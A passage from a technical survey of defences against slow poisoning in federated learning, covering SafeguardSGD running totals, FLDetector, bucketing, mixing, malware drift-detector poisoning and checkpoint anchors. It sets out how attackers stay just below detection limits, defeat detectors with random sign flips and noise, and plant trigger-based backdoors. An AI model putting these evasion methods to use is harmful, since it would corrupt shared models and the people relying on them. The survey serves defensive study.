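where *g* is the gradient that contributor *i* sent in round *k*, *t*₀ is the round in which the current window began, and |*G*ₖ| is the number of contributors the server still trusted in round *k*. Every round has the same four steps:

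1. The server receives a gradient from each trusted contributor and adds it to both of that contributor's totals.
2. For each window, it looks for a central total, which is one that has more than half of all the contributors within a set distance of it.
3. It removes any contributor whose total, in either window, is more than twice that distance from the central one.
4. It averages the round's gradients and moves the model. A contributor removed in step 3 counts for the last time.

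When a window ends, its totals restart from zero. In the basic version, a removed contributor never returns.

Momentum includes old gradients in each update, which requires smaller steps. Running totals avoid this problem. SafeguardSGD uses old gradients only to decide which contributors to trust and updates the model with fresh ones, so a window of several thousand rounds doesn't make the updates out of date.

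### How long detection takes

Take a model with one parameter again, and suppose the server removes anyone whose total is more than 4σ√*T* from the centre after *T* rounds. At any given moment, about one honest total in 16,000 would lie that far out by chance. A contributor who adds a push *b* every round crosses the limit when *bT* exceeds 4σ√*T*, which happens after

$$T = \left(\frac{4\sigma}{b}\right)^2$$

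rounds. That is 178 rounds for a push of 0.3σ and about 17,800 for a push of 0.03σ.

The slower attacker also pushes more in total before the server removes it. An attacker's total is 16σ²/*b*, which is 53σ for the stronger push and 533σ for the weaker one.

A patient attacker would choose a push that never crosses the limit. If the totals restart every *W* rounds, the largest such push is 4σ/√*W* per round. The table shows what this allows over 10,000 rounds:

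| Rounds before the totals restart | Largest hidden push per round | Hidden total after 10,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4σ | 40,000σ |
| 100 | 0.4σ | 4,000σ |
| 400 | 0.2σ | 2,000σ |
| 2,500 | 0.08σ | 800σ |
| 10,000 (no restart) | 0.04σ | 400σ |

A longer window reduces the push an attacker can hide in each round, but the total they can hide over time keeps growing. Even if the running sum never restarts, this total grows as √*T*, where *T* is the number of rounds, so it doubles from 400σ after 10,000 rounds to 800σ after 40,000.

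These figures are illustrative and ignore the pull of honest training. They also describe one contributor's pushes, so if attackers make up a share δ of the group, the average moves by only δ times as much. In a steep direction, honest training pulls the model back, and the push per round determines how far the model ends up from its best setting. Lengthening the window from 400 to 10,000 rounds therefore cuts that distance to a fifth. In a flat direction, honest training doesn't pull the model back, so the pushes add up in full.

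### Why one long total isn't enough

An unbroken total is dangerous, even though it looks best in the table, because an attacker can behave honestly for most of a run and then use the whole allowance in one burst. In the example, the 400σ allowance is enough for 100 consecutive pushes of 4σ.

Allen-Zhu and colleagues carried out such an attack on an earlier algorithm by Alistarh, Allen-Zhu and Li (2018), whose totals never restart. The attacker first trained a model honestly to measure how far an ordinary contributor's total strays over a whole run, then deviated by that much within five epochs (passes through the training data). Four of ten contributors multiplied their gradients by −5 while the other six were honest, so the average gradient pointed backwards at 1.4 times its normal length.

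When the burst came in the first half of training, the model broke down within one epoch. When it came late in training, accuracy fell to 11% within two epochs and never recovered above 40%. The earlier algorithm was designed for bowl-shaped problems, and its guarantee doesn't cover neural networks.

A short window limits bursts, and a long one limits slow pushes. In the one-parameter example, a server using both 400-round and 10,000-round windows would allow at most 80σ in any short window and 400σ over the whole run. SafeguardSGD also needs two windows for its proof, which has two parts that require different window lengths. One part shows that the loss keeps falling, and the other shows that the model escapes saddle points, where the slope is zero but the loss still falls in some direction.

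### What the guarantee promises

The proof works because pushes do lasting harm by adding up. When the loss is bowl-shaped, the excess loss grows with the square of the model's distance from the best value, and if nothing pulls the model back, that distance is the step size times the total push. Limiting the total push therefore limits the harm.

To bring the slope below a small value ε in a fixed share of the rounds, SafeguardSGD needs, up to constants and logarithmic factors,

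$$T \approx \left(\delta^2 + \frac{1}{n}\right)\frac{f(x_0) - \min f}{\varepsilon^4}$$

rounds, where *f*(*x*₀) is the loss at the start. The attackers may make up any share below half. The corresponding bound for worker momentum has δ in place of δ², which makes a large difference when attackers are few. In the earlier example, where 1% of 6,500 contributors were hostile, SafeguardSGD needs about 1.65 times as many rounds as it would without attackers, compared with 66 times under the bound for momentum.

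But the two proofs make different assumptions, and Allen-Zhu and colleagues caution that their results aren't directly comparable with those of Karimireddy and colleagues. SafeguardSGD's proof assumes that every honest gradient lies within a fixed distance of the true one, while the proof for momentum assumes only that the variance is bounded. SafeguardSGD also requires all honest contributors' gradients to have the same average, and each contributor to keep the same identity.

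### A test with ten contributors

Allen-Zhu and colleagues trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10 and the harder, 100-class CIFAR-100. Four of the ten contributors were malicious. The long window covered six epochs, and the short window covered one epoch, or 500 rounds. In practice, the server set its limit by measuring how far apart the totals were in each round, and removed any contributor whose total was more than about 1.5 times the typical distance from the centre.

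In the first attack, ALIE, malicious contributors shifted every parameter by 0.3σ. After 100 rounds, the totals of any two honest contributors were 5.3 to 6.3 apart, while those of an honest and a malicious contributor were at least 12.5 apart. SafeguardSGD had removed all four attackers by round 150 of about 70,000.

These distances agree well with simple arithmetic. For each parameter, the squared gap between two honest totals is typically 2*T*σ². The gap between an honest and a malicious total is typically

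$$T\sigma^2 + b^2T^2$$

because the malicious updates carry almost no noise of their own. After 100 rounds at *b* = 0.3σ, the two values are 200σ² and 1,000σ², so the malicious total should be about 2.2 times as far away. The measured ratio was also roughly 2.2.

In a single round, Krum accepts the malicious update because it is closer to the honest updates than they are to each other. By these formulas, after 11 rounds the attacker's running total is as far from the honest totals as they are from each other, and in later rounds it is farther away.

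The next table gives the final accuracy, in percent, for SafeguardSGD with both windows and the range for the memoryless rules. The memoryless rules were Krum, the coordinate-wise median, the geometric median (the point with the smallest total distance to all the updates) and Zeno, which tests each update on a few examples. Training on the honest contributors alone gave 91.7% on CIFAR-10 and 68.0% on CIFAR-100.

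| What the attackers sent | SafeguardSGD, CIFAR-10 | Memoryless rules, CIFAR-10 | SafeguardSGD, CIFAR-100 | Memoryless rules, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALIE | 91.8 | 21–33 | 68.0 | 5–11 |
| Reversed gradients | 92.1 | 22–71 | 68.1 | 2–28 |
| Gradients 1,000 rounds old | 91.4 | 29–79 | 66.4 | 4–45 |
| Gradients from wrong labels | 92.4 | 32–92 | 68.8 | 5–68 |
| Reversed gradients × 0.6 | 89.3 | 12–74 | 60.0 | 1–5 |
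| Reversed gradients × 0.7 | 92.1 | 15–33 | 64.9 | 1–3 |

Memory doesn't explain all of SafeguardSGD's lead over the memoryless rules. SafeguardSGD didn't catch contributors who sent old gradients or gradients from wrong labels. It averaged them in, which did almost no harm on CIFAR-10. Several of the other rules did badly against these same attacks because they effectively picked one noisy gradient out of ten and discarded the rest. Against reversed gradients, averaging everyone's updates with no defence gave 81.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10, better than every memoryless rule in the table. Only the results for attacks that do real harm are much use for judging the value of running totals.

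### Staying just below the limit

The last two rows show attacks that Allen-Zhu and colleagues designed against their own algorithm. Each malicious contributor reverses its gradient and shrinks it so that the contributor's running total barely reaches the limit. When the gradients were multiplied by 0.6, SafeguardSGD never removed anyone, and accuracy fell by about two points on CIFAR-10 and eight on CIFAR-100.

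The damage is modest because six honest gradients outweigh four reversed ones that are 0.6 times as large. The average still points in the right direction but is only about 36% of its usual length, so the attack mainly slows training.

At a factor of 0.7, the attackers did less harm because the server began to catch them. The version with two windows removed one, two and four of the four attackers in three runs on CIFAR-10, and two in every run on CIFAR-100. A version with a single window of three epochs removed only one attacker in three CIFAR-100 runs, and accuracy was about 60% instead of 65%.

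This attack reverses the honest gradient, so its direction changes during training. It doesn't test the case in the earlier arithmetic, where an attacker pushes in one fixed direction just below the limit. Allen-Zhu and colleagues also ran ALIE with a shift of 1.5σ and 24 attackers in a group of 50, and report a similar outcome. But a running total catches larger shifts more easily, so a shift of 0.03σ over a very long run would be a harder test.

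Another untested case is an attack that pushes only a few parameters. SafeguardSGD measures distance over the whole model, so it shares Krum's weakness in large networks. Suppose an attacker sends honest gradients for a million-parameter model but adds σ to 100 of the parameters each round. With a limit of 1.5 times the typical distance, the server would take about 25,000 rounds to detect the attacker, who by then would have pushed each of those parameters by 25,000σ. If the attacker added σ to all million parameters, the server would need about three rounds. None of the attacks in the table was a backdoor, and a backdoor may need to change only a small part of a network. A separate limit for each parameter would catch the attacker far sooner, but it would also be more likely to remove an honest contributor with unusual data.

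### Letting removed contributors back in

Permanent removal is harsh on a contributor whose equipment fails for a few days and then recovers. Allen-Zhu and colleagues therefore tested a version that readmits everyone every six epochs when it uses two windows, or every three when it uses one. Accuracy stayed high under the ALIE attack.

If the server needs up to 150 rounds to catch the attackers after each restart, they can act in at most 5% of rounds with the longer interval between restarts and 10% with the shorter one. This version also works if contributors exchange identities when the totals restart, but an attacker who can change identity more often can avoid being linked to its earlier total.

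An attacker gains little by alternating honest and malicious rounds, the tactic that Zhang, Yang and colleagues designed *EnCAgg* to counter. A contributor who adds 0.3σ every second round averages 0.15σ per round and crosses the 4σ√*T* limit after 711 rounds instead of 178. The honest rounds don't cancel the earlier pushes, though they might in a system that awards points for trust.

Running totals are much less useful when contributors seldom take part. After eight contributions, the most any Gboard phone made to a model, the limit is 4σ√8, or 11.3σ. A phone can therefore push by as much as 1.4σ each time without crossing it. A contributor that takes part 600 times, as in the MNIST test of PoisonedFL, can push by only 0.16σ each time. The totals would cover different rounds for different phones, so the server would have to subtract each round's typical gradient before comparing them. It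 would also have to see and store individual contributions, which secure aggregation is meant to prevent.

### FLDetector and the consistent attacker

*FLDetector* (2022) also keeps a history for each contributor, but looks for inconsistency instead of accumulation. Honest updates all come from the same local data, so they should change predictably as the model moves. The server predicts each contributor's next update from its previous one:

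$$\hat g_{i,t} = g_{i,t-1} + \hat H_t\,(w_t - w_{t-1})$$

The matrix *Ĥ* estimates the curvature, which indicates how much the gradient should have changed since the last round. The server averages the gap between each contributor's predicted and actual gradients over ten rounds and flags contributors whose average gap is unusually large.

This check misses an attacker that adds the same amount *b* to its gradient every round. In the one-parameter bowl, an honest gradient is μ(*x* − *x*\*), so it changes by exactly μ times the model's movement. Because *b* is in both the previous update and the current one, the prediction is still exact. FLDetector in effect subtracts consecutive updates, which cancels a constant push, while SafeguardSGD adds them, so the push builds up.

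Xie, Fang and Gong tested FLDetector against PoisonedFL and seven other attacks. Gong also helped design FLDetector. They ran the detector for 300 rounds with every contributor taking part, removed anyone it flagged, and trained a new model under the median. The table compares the resulting percentage error rates on MNIST with those under the median alone.

| Attack | Median alone | FLDetector, then median |
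|---|---|---|
| None | 4.7 | 4.7 |
| Fang | 8.4 | 4.7 |
| MPAF | 8.7 | 4.7 |
| ALIE | 4.3 | 6.7 |
| Min-Max | 8.5 | 95.2 |
| Min-Sum | 6.3 | 99.7 |
| PoisonedFL | 86.5 | 90.0 |

FLDetector, which flags contributors whose updates are inconsistent, eliminated the effect of the Fang attack and MPAF, both of which often change direction and so partly cancel themselves out. It flagged none of PoisonedFL's contributors, because their updates are consistent and accumulate.

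The Min-Max and Min-Sum attacks keep malicious updates within the distances found among honest ones. The median alone withstood both attacks fairly well, but after FLDetector ran, the model was worse than random guessing. Fake contributors started out as a sixth of the group, so the detector probably removed most of the honest contributors and left the attackers in the majority.

### Counting changes of sign

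A server could try to detect PoisonedFL by its unusual consistency. Xie, Fang and Gong built a detector that counts how many of a contributor's parameters change sign between consecutive updates and averages the count over recent rounds. Honest updates change sign often because of noise, while PoisonedFL's never do. The server splits contributors into two groups by this average and removes the group with fewer changes, unless the difference between the groups is small enough to be chance.

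The detector caught the original attack on CIFAR-10. Xie, Fang and Gong then adapted the attack so that each malicious update reverses randomly chosen signs but gives those parameters almost no weight. Once the attacker reversed more than about 8% of the signs, the detector caught none of the fake contributors, and the attack still ruined the model.

This worked because the detector ignored size and counted a reversed sign as a full change even if the push behind it was negligible. At 8%, the attacker loses only about 8% of its total push, so a running total would still grow at 92% of its former speed and take about 18% more rounds to cross a limit.

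A companion detector looked for fake contributors whose updates were too similar to one another within each round, averaging the result over 20 rounds. The attacker defeated it by adding a different random vector to each fake contributor's copy of the malicious update. The random vector had to be about 1.2 times as long as the malicious update, yet the models still ended up close to random guessing. The copies kept the same signs, so they still added up while much of the noise cancelled.

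None of the eight defences that Xie, Fang and Gong tested used running totals like SafeguardSGD's, so PoisonedFL's success doesn't show that it would defeat such totals. PoisonedFL would probably have to change its approach, because it finds the right strength by trial and error, and a defence that removes contributors permanently could remove the attacker's after any failed trial. An attacker with a large supply of new fake accounts could tolerate some of those removals.

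### Later detectors

Gupta et al. (2022), in *Long-Short History Of Gradients is All You Need*, also combined a short and a long history of each contributor's gradients to distinguish malicious contributors from unreliable ones. They report success with up to 47.5% of the group malicious and 10% unreliable.

More recent designs use memory in other ways. *Robust Federated Learning for Malicious Clients using Loss Trend Deviation Detection* (2026) tracks each contributor's loss and flags the contributor if the loss stops falling or jumps abruptly. To counter attackers who adapt, the server keeps the influence of recently flagged contributors low until they have behaved steadily for a while. The experiments used MNIST and attackers who manipulated their losses. A contributor whose loss falls smoothly would not be flagged, even if its updates were all biased in the same direction.

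*GShield* (2025) learns what the group's normal updates look like during an initial period assumed to be free of attackers, then compares later updates with that baseline. The server doesn't add up small deviations, so an attacker who joins later could pass each comparison by staying within the normal range.

*Toward Malicious Clients Detection in Federated Learning* (2025) makes the strongest claim about adaptive attackers, but its method, SafeFL, doesn't add up past updates. The server creates artificial data, measures the loss of each contributor's model on it and compares the losses with their median. In tests on five datasets against eleven attacks, one of them designed to adapt to SafeFL, it identified malicious contributors better than existing detectors, including FLDetector. Because SafeFL judges what a contributor's model does rather than how its parameters have moved, these results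 don't show how well a long running total would work against an attacker who knows the limit and has thousands of rounds to stay below it.

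## Can a slow attack be told apart from honest differences and change?

Defenses that use momentum or running totals treat a contributor as suspicious if their updates keep differing from everyone else's in the same direction. This works if everyone's data come from the same distribution, because honest updates then differ only by noise, which averages out over time. But honest contributors also differ in lasting ways. Someone who types in a minority dialect pushes a keyboard model in the same direction every round, just as a patient attacker does.

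### Ten contributors who disagree with ninety

Suppose 100 contributors train a model with one parameter. In each round, every contributor sends the ordinary pull towards zero plus a number of their own. That number varies from round to round with a standard deviation of 1, around a mean of 0 for 90 contributors and 1 for the other ten. If all 100 are honest, the true average is 0.1. If the ten are attackers imitating people with unusual data, the true average is 0.

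The two groups overlap in any one round, but tracking contributors across rounds separates them easily. With momentum at β = 0.99, the noise in each contributor's running average falls to 0.07, so the groups lie 14 standard deviations apart. The running totals of the ten exceed the earlier limit of 4σ√*T* after about 16 rounds.

Using memory, the server has picked out the right ten contributors, but it can't tell whether they are honest, because the records look the same in both cases. Its answer will be off by 0.1 if it removes honest contributors or keeps attackers. The safest answer is 0.05, which is off by 0.05 in either case.

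Without the noise, this is the proof that Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, give for a lower bound on error. They write ζ² for the heterogeneity, which is the largest allowed average squared distance between one honest contributor's noise-free gradient and the honest average. For any algorithm, there is a problem on which

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\nabla f(\hat x)\rVert^2 \ge \Omega(\delta\zeta^2) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathbb{E}[f(\hat x)] - f(x^*) \ge \Omega\!\left(\frac{\delta\zeta^2}{\mu}\right)$$

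In the example, δ and ζ² are both 0.1. The proof's constant is a quarter, so the squared gradient is at least 0.0025, or 0.05². (The published constant for the loss is twice as large as it should be because the proof drops a factor of one half, but this doesn't affect the form of the result.) The floor for rules that ignore the sender had σ² in place of ζ², and a server could get below that floor by keeping records. Neither keeping records nor running more rounds gets a server below this one.

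The paper's convergence proof shows how much memory can do. Once the running averages have built up, the expected squared distance between two honest ones is at most

$$24(1-\beta)\,\sigma^2 + 12\,\zeta^2$$

Raising β from 0 to 0.99 cuts the first coefficient from 24 to 0.24 and leaves the second at 12. *Byzantine-Resilient SGD in High Dimensions on Heterogeneous Data* (Data and Diggavi, 2020) found the same split with a different method. Larger batches shrink the noise terms in its bound, but an error that depends on how much the datasets differ remains even when every honest contributor computes an exact gradient. If all the datasets were identical, exact gradients would be identical too, and the server could take a majority vote.

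### How many attackers are too many?

A fixed limit on heterogeneity is often unrealistic. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, give an example with two honest contributors, one whose gradient is θ (the model's single parameter) and one whose gradient is always 0. The variance between them is θ²/4, which has no upper limit. They therefore let the differences grow with the slope of the honest average loss, *L*:

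$$\frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{i\in H}\lVert\nabla L_i(\theta)-\nabla L(\theta)\rVert^2 \le G^2 + B^2\,\lVert\nabla L(\theta)\rVert^2$$

Here *H* is the set of honest contributors, *G* measures the disagreement that remains at the best setting, and *B* measures how fast disagreement grows away from it. With *f* attackers among *n* contributors, they prove that an algorithm can guarantee an excess loss of at most ε only if

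$$\frac{f}{n} < \frac{1}{2+B^2} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \varepsilon \ge \frac{1}{8\mu}\cdot\frac{f}{n-(2+B^2)f}\,G^2$$

When *B* is 0, the attackers must make up half the group to rule out any guarantee. In the two-contributor example, *B*² is 1 and the threshold falls to a third. When *B*² is 8, the threshold is a tenth.

The proof again uses two cases that look alike. The losses of *f* contributors rise steeply away from one value, those of another *f* rise steeply away from a distant value, and everyone else's loss is nearly flat. Either group of *f* could be the attackers. The majority's losses are too flat to help the server tell which, and once *f* reaches the threshold, the two values can be arbitrarily far apart.

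These are worst cases, and real problems can be easier. Karimireddy and colleagues point out that a large enough network may fit every contributor's data at once. The honest gradients then all shrink to zero at the same parameter values, so honest contributors agree more as training proceeds and a persistent push becomes easier to spot. Under this assumption, their bound has no floor.

But the assumption has to hold quite precisely. The proof requires *B*² to be below 1/(60*c*δ). With 1% attackers (δ = 0.01) and the constant *c* = 4,000 proved for centred clipping, that limit is 1/2,400. A network also can't satisfy two groups who want different outputs for the same input. Even a perfect fit to honest data doesn't rule out a backdoor whose trigger never occurs in those data.

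### What strict filters cost honest minorities

Suppose the server removes the ten and they turn out to be honest. The model now settles at 0 instead of the best setting, 0.1/μ. The loss rises by 0.095/μ for each of the ten and falls by 0.005/μ for each of the 90. The average loss rises by only 0.005/μ, so a developer who looked only at the average would hardly notice the harm to the ten.

Karimireddy and colleagues measured this effect with 20 honest contributors and no attackers. They trained a digit recogniser on data in which each class was rarer than the one before, and divided the images by class so that contributors held different digits. Plain averaging reached 98.8% accuracy, while the median reached 80.4%, the geometric median 82.6% and Krum 89.9%. These three lower figures correspond to learning only the two or three most common digits. When every contributor had the same mix of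 digits, all three rules exceeded 97%.

Earlier experiments had shown a similar failure when contributors' data came from one source, and larger batches fixed it by reducing the noise. Larger batches don't help here, because they make a contributor's gradient more precise but no more similar to other contributors' gradients.

Attackers can also exploit the differences between honest contributors. In the mimic attack, all the attackers copy a single honest contributor in every round, which gives that contributor's data several times their proper weight. Filtering by running total can't remove the copies without also removing the contributor they imitate. A check for exact duplicates would catch the simplest version, but attackers could presumably evade it by adding a little noise.

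### Mixing the updates first

As a remedy, Karimireddy and colleagues propose bucketing, a step before the aggregation rule. The server shuffles the updates, divides them into buckets of *s*, averages each bucket and passes only the averages to the median, Krum or another rule. If half the contributors always send +1 and half always send −1, the median of their updates is one of those two values. With buckets of two, about half the buckets average 0, and the median of the averages is 0.

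On average, bucketing divides the squared distance between honest inputs by the bucket size, *s*. But one attacker can spoil a whole bucket, so the attackers' share may grow by a factor of *s*. In the example with 100 contributors, ten attackers could spoil ten of the 25 buckets if each bucket holds four inputs, and all ten buckets if each holds ten.

Buckets of four wouldn't restore the influence of an honest group of ten either. About 65% of the buckets would contain no members of that group, so the median would stay at 0, ignoring noise.

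The table gives percent accuracy on digits that differ between contributors. The mimic test used 25 contributors, five of them malicious, and equally common digits, so its results aren't directly comparable with those from the test without attackers.

| Rule | No attackers | No attackers, buckets of two | Mimic | Mimic, buckets of two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 98.8 | 98.7 | 92.7 | 92.7 |
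| Krum | 89.9 | 93.3 | 37.3 | 53.2 |
| Median | 80.4 | 95.6 | 64.3 | 78.6 |
| Geometric median | 82.6 | 97.3 | 78.9 | 91.2 |
| Centred clipping | 98.8 | 98.8 | 91.5 | 92.6 |

Bucketing recovers much of what the strict rules lose. Centred clipping has little need for bucketing because it keeps part of every update, but as described earlier, it is vulnerable to attacks on its reference point.

The shuffle is also a gamble. In some rounds, similar contributors land in the same buckets and the differences don't shrink at all, which gives an attacker an opening. Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing by Mixing*, replace the random buckets with nearest-neighbour mixing. The server replaces each update *x* with the average of the *n* − *f* updates closest to it, counting itself:

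$$y_i = \frac{1}{n-f}\sum_{j=1}^{n-f} x_{i:j}$$

where *x*ᵢ:ⱼ is the *j*th nearest update to *x*ᵢ. The server then applies an ordinary rule to the mixed updates.

In the example with *f* = 10, again without noise, each of the 90 averages its 90 nearest neighbours, which are all at 0, so it stays there. Each of the ten averages ten neighbours at 1 and 80 at 0, so it moves to 0.11. The median is still 0. If the server instead sets *f* to 5, everyone averages 95 updates, and the 90 move to 0.053. The median moves with them, close to the best compromise, but the method then has no guarantee against ten attackers. In choosing *f*, the developer is therefore partly deciding how large an honest minority they are willing to ignore.

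The method's guarantee concerns a coefficient κ. The squared error of the result is at most κ times the variance of the honest updates, and no rule can have a κ below *f*/(*n* − 2*f*). Mixing turns a rule with coefficient κ into one with a coefficient of at most

$$\kappa' = \frac{8f}{n-f}\,(\kappa+1)$$

This gives an error of the same order as the lower bound in every round, while bucketing does so only on average. But by the paper's formulas, mixing lowers the median's coefficient from about 4.1 to 0.41 when one participant in 100 is an attacker. With ten attackers, the coefficient rises from about 5.1 to 5.4, so mixing doesn't improve the guarantee.

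In experiments, mixing helped more than these constants suggest. Allouah and colleagues used worker momentum to train a digit recogniser with 17 contributors whose data differed greatly, four of them malicious. They tried five attacks, including the hidden attack ALIE and the mimic attack. The table shows the highest accuracy reached in each training run under the most damaging attack. Without attackers, the model reached 98.0%.

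| Rule | Alone | With bucketing | With mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 10.2 | 36.1 | 70.1 |
| Geometric median | 57.9 | 39.8 | 75.3 |
| Median | 19.5 | 42.8 | 75.2 |
| Trimmed mean | 27.5 | 42.8 | 79.0 |

Mixing wasn't always best. Against ALIE, the geometric median reached 92.0% alone and 81.3% with mixing. But a developer doesn't know which attack is coming, so the worst case is the more useful measure, and a loss of 19 points or more is still large.

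Mixing also takes more computation than bucketing because the server has to compare every pair of updates. In a Gboard round of 6,500 phones, that would mean about 21 million comparisons, each over millions of parameters.

### When the data change

Honest data also change over time. When a new name appears in the news, many people start typing it, and their updates shift together. A running total can still work here because it is based on comparing contributors with one another, and the centre of their updates moves too. A comparison with a fixed baseline would flag nearly everybody.

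However, change often starts with a few people. If ten contributors pick up a new word before the rest and this shifts their updates by one standard deviation, they are in the same position as the ten in the example. A server that keeps running totals could expel them within about 16 rounds of participation, just as they were supplying information the model needed.

Some developers use a drift detector, a program that flags new data unlike a model's training data, so that people can check the flagged data and the model can learn from it. Malware detection depends on this kind of updating because malicious programs keep changing. In *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*, Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026) tested attacks on a drift detector and a malware classifier working together.

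The defender trains a malware classifier and a detector of unusual files on older programs. Each month a person examines the 500 new files that look least like the training data and blocks any malware among them. The most unusual files are then added to the next training set. A malicious file gets through only if the classifier labels it harmless and the detector doesn't rank it in the top 500.

Yang and colleagues used two collections:

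| | Bodmas (Windows programs) | Androzoo (Android apps) |
|---|---|---|
| Initial training, malware | 4,741 | 4,542 |
| Initial training, harmless | 17,565 | 40,947 |
| Later month, malware | 2,494 | 406 |
| Later month, harmless | 3,718 | 3,697 |

The person therefore examines about 8% of the month's files in Bodmas and 12% in Androzoo. In Androzoo, 500 inspections would catch every malicious file if the detector ranked the files perfectly.

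The attacker knows a random tenth of the initial training data and uses it to build substitute models. For the poisoning attack, the attacker adds a trigger pattern to harmless programs and uploads them to a public collection that the defender uses for training data. The labels are correct, so a quick manual check would reveal nothing wrong. After the defender retrains the model, the attacker adds the same pattern to malware. The attacker can only add features to a file, since removing them might break the program, and in the Bodmas dataset can change only 17 of the 2,381 features. Yang and colleagues averaged the results over 30 runs.

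Adding more poisoned files could lower the attacker's success against the combined system when the detector was CADE, which measures how far a file lies from the typical members of each class. CADE compresses each file into a few numbers and learns to reconstruct the file from them. When there are many different poisoned files, it can't fit them all near the centre of the harmless class and spreads them further out. Files with the trigger then look unusual and end up in the top 500.

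Even without poisoning, increasing an already large change to a file could also make the attack less successful once CADE was added. Against the classifier alone, one version of the attack on Bodmas succeeded 78% of the time with the smallest permitted change and 100% with the largest. Transcendent, the other detector, measures distance from the boundary between the classes, so it may not flag a file that lies far on the harmless side. A larger change can therefore make a file easier for CADE to detect but harder for Transcendent.

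The study shows that an attacker has to deceive two differently built models at once, which is harder than deceiving the classifier alone. It doesn't test slow drift, because all the poison arrives in one retraining. A patient attacker could add a little each month, so that each new version of the detector learned to treat the previous month's poison as normal. Spreading the same total amount of poison over a dozen retraining cycles would show whether this works better.

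The human check is the most important part of the design for telling honest change from attack, because an analyst can examine what a file does. Comparing updates cannot provide that evidence. In federated learning, the server never receives the underlying data, so nobody can make the equivalent check.

### Contributors without a history

Every defence based on records also needs to recognise returning contributors. Karimireddy and colleagues warned that records lose their value if different contributors can be malicious each round. An attacker with enough accounts can arrange this.

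The limit of 4σ√*T* gives a rough idea of the advantage. It allows one account that contributes 600 times to push by a total of 98σ, while 600 accounts that contribute once each can push by 4σ each, or 2,400σ in all. Fake accounts also raise δ, the attackers' share, which all the guarantees depend on.

The server could give newcomers little weight until they have built a record. But most honest people who contribute only once would then have almost no influence, and they may well differ from regular users. A patient attacker could also let its accounts age before using them.

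Secure aggregation creates the same problem even when every contributor takes part regularly, because the server receives only sums and so can't track each contributor's total or remove anyone. Centred clipping still works, but a hostile device could skip it unless the system required a cryptographic proof that the update was within the limit. That proof would cover only the current round.

Registering participants in advance, as Karimireddy and colleagues suggest, makes accounts harder to create and identities more stable. But someone must then hold a list of who takes part, and people without the required documents or approved devices are left out. An independent registrar could reduce the privacy risk by checking identities and giving each person a single pseudonym, letting the server link contributions without learning names.

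Linking a person's updates can expose private information even under a pseudonym. Averaging 600 updates from one person reduces the noise to about 4% of its original size. A server can then detect a persistent shift of 0.3σ and its direction, whether it comes from an attack or from an honest person's habits. In a keyboard model, an honest person's shift might reveal a language, an illness or a religion.

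Keeping records for groups would be a compromise. The server could assign registered contributors to fixed groups of 50, use secure aggregation within each group and keep a running total for the group alone. Suppose one member pushes by *b* in every round. The group's average shifts by *b*/50 while its noise falls to σ/√50, so the total crosses the limit after

$$T = 50\left(\frac{4\sigma}{b}\right)^2$$

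rounds. For a push of 0.3σ, detection takes about 8,900 rounds instead of 178. Larger groups give more privacy and delay detection in the same proportion. When the server finally removes the group, it may also remove 49 honest people.

The groups would have to keep the same members for their totals to be meaningful, and this weakens the privacy they offer. If one person leaves, comparing the group's averages before and after gives a hint of what that person contributed, and the hint becomes clearer over many rounds. Registration and group records would also do little against malware that infects genuine phones, as imagined in XFED, because the owners have already registered and built up an honest record.

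## What does anchoring to a trusted checkpoint guarantee?

To limit drift, the developer saves a copy of the model while they trust it, called the anchor, and limits how far later versions can move from it. Because this limit applies to the model itself, the server needs no record of who contributed or who caused the drift. An anchor therefore works under secure aggregation, against infected phones with good track records, and in a system like Cursor's, where users send no updates.

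### How far the model can move

The strictest kind of anchor sets a maximum distance *R*. After each round, the server measures how far the new parameters *w* are from the anchor *a*. If the distance is more than *R*, it moves the model straight back towards the anchor until the distance is exactly *R*:

$$w \leftarrow a + (w-a)\cdot\min\left(1,\frac{R}{\lVert w-a\rVert}\right)$$

This operation, called projection onto a ball of radius *R*, applies the norm-clipping formula to the model's total movement since the anchor instead of to a single update.

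Suppose a server clips every update to a length of *C* = 1. If all the updates point the same way, the model can move a distance of *TC* in *T* rounds. A fixed anchor with radius *R* = 50 keeps the model within 50 of the anchor, no matter how many rounds it trains. A developer may want to replace the anchor with the current model every *k* rounds (*k* = 500 in the table) to make room for new learning. Each new anchor can then be *R* away from the last, so the total drift can reach (*T*/*k*)*R*.

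| Rounds | Clipping only | Fixed anchor | Anchor replaced every 500 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 500 | 50 | 50 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 50 | 100 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 50 | 1,000 |
| 100,000 | 100,000 | 50 | 10,000 |

In the long run, replacing the anchor has the same effect as clipping each round at *R*/*k*, or 0.1. This makes worst-case drift ten times slower but does not limit how far the model can eventually drift.

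The table assumes that attackers control the whole update. If they make up 1% of contributors, they can move the average by only 0.01 per round. A fixed anchor would stop them after 5,000 rounds, when they had moved the model by 50. An anchor replaced every 500 rounds would never stop them, because they move the model by only 5 between replacements.

A server can also return the model to the anchor every *k* rounds. The model then stays within *kC* of the anchor, or 500 in the example, but each reset discards everything it has learned since the anchor.

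All these limits apply to distance over the whole model, so, like Krum and SafeguardSGD, they are weak against large changes to a few parameters. In a model with a million parameters, a distance of 50 could mean that every parameter has moved by 0.05, or that 100 parameters have moved by 5 and the rest not at all.

### An anchor that follows the model

Some training methods use a running average of recent models as the anchor:

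$$a \leftarrow (1-\gamma)\,a + \gamma\,w$$

With γ = 0.01, the original model's weight in this average falls to 37% after 100 rounds and to less than 0.005% after 1,000. Keeping the model within *R* of such an anchor therefore doesn't permanently limit its distance from the original. When the model is at the limit of *R* = 50, the anchor moves 0.5 towards it in each round, which lets the model move another 0.5. After 10,000 rounds, it can be about 5,000 from where it started.

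A slower attacker never reaches the limit. If the model moves at a steady speed *v*, the average trails it by about *v*/γ. A push that moves the model by 0.1 per round keeps the gap at 10, well below the limit of 50, but moves the model by 1,000 in total after 10,000 rounds.

### Penalties on distance

A soft anchor has no fixed radius. The developer adds a penalty to the loss that grows with the square of the distance from the anchor:

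$$L(w) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert w-a\rVert^2$$

The number λ sets the strength of the penalty. In the one-parameter bowl used earlier, where μ is the curvature, *x*\* the best value and *b* a constant push, the model comes to rest at

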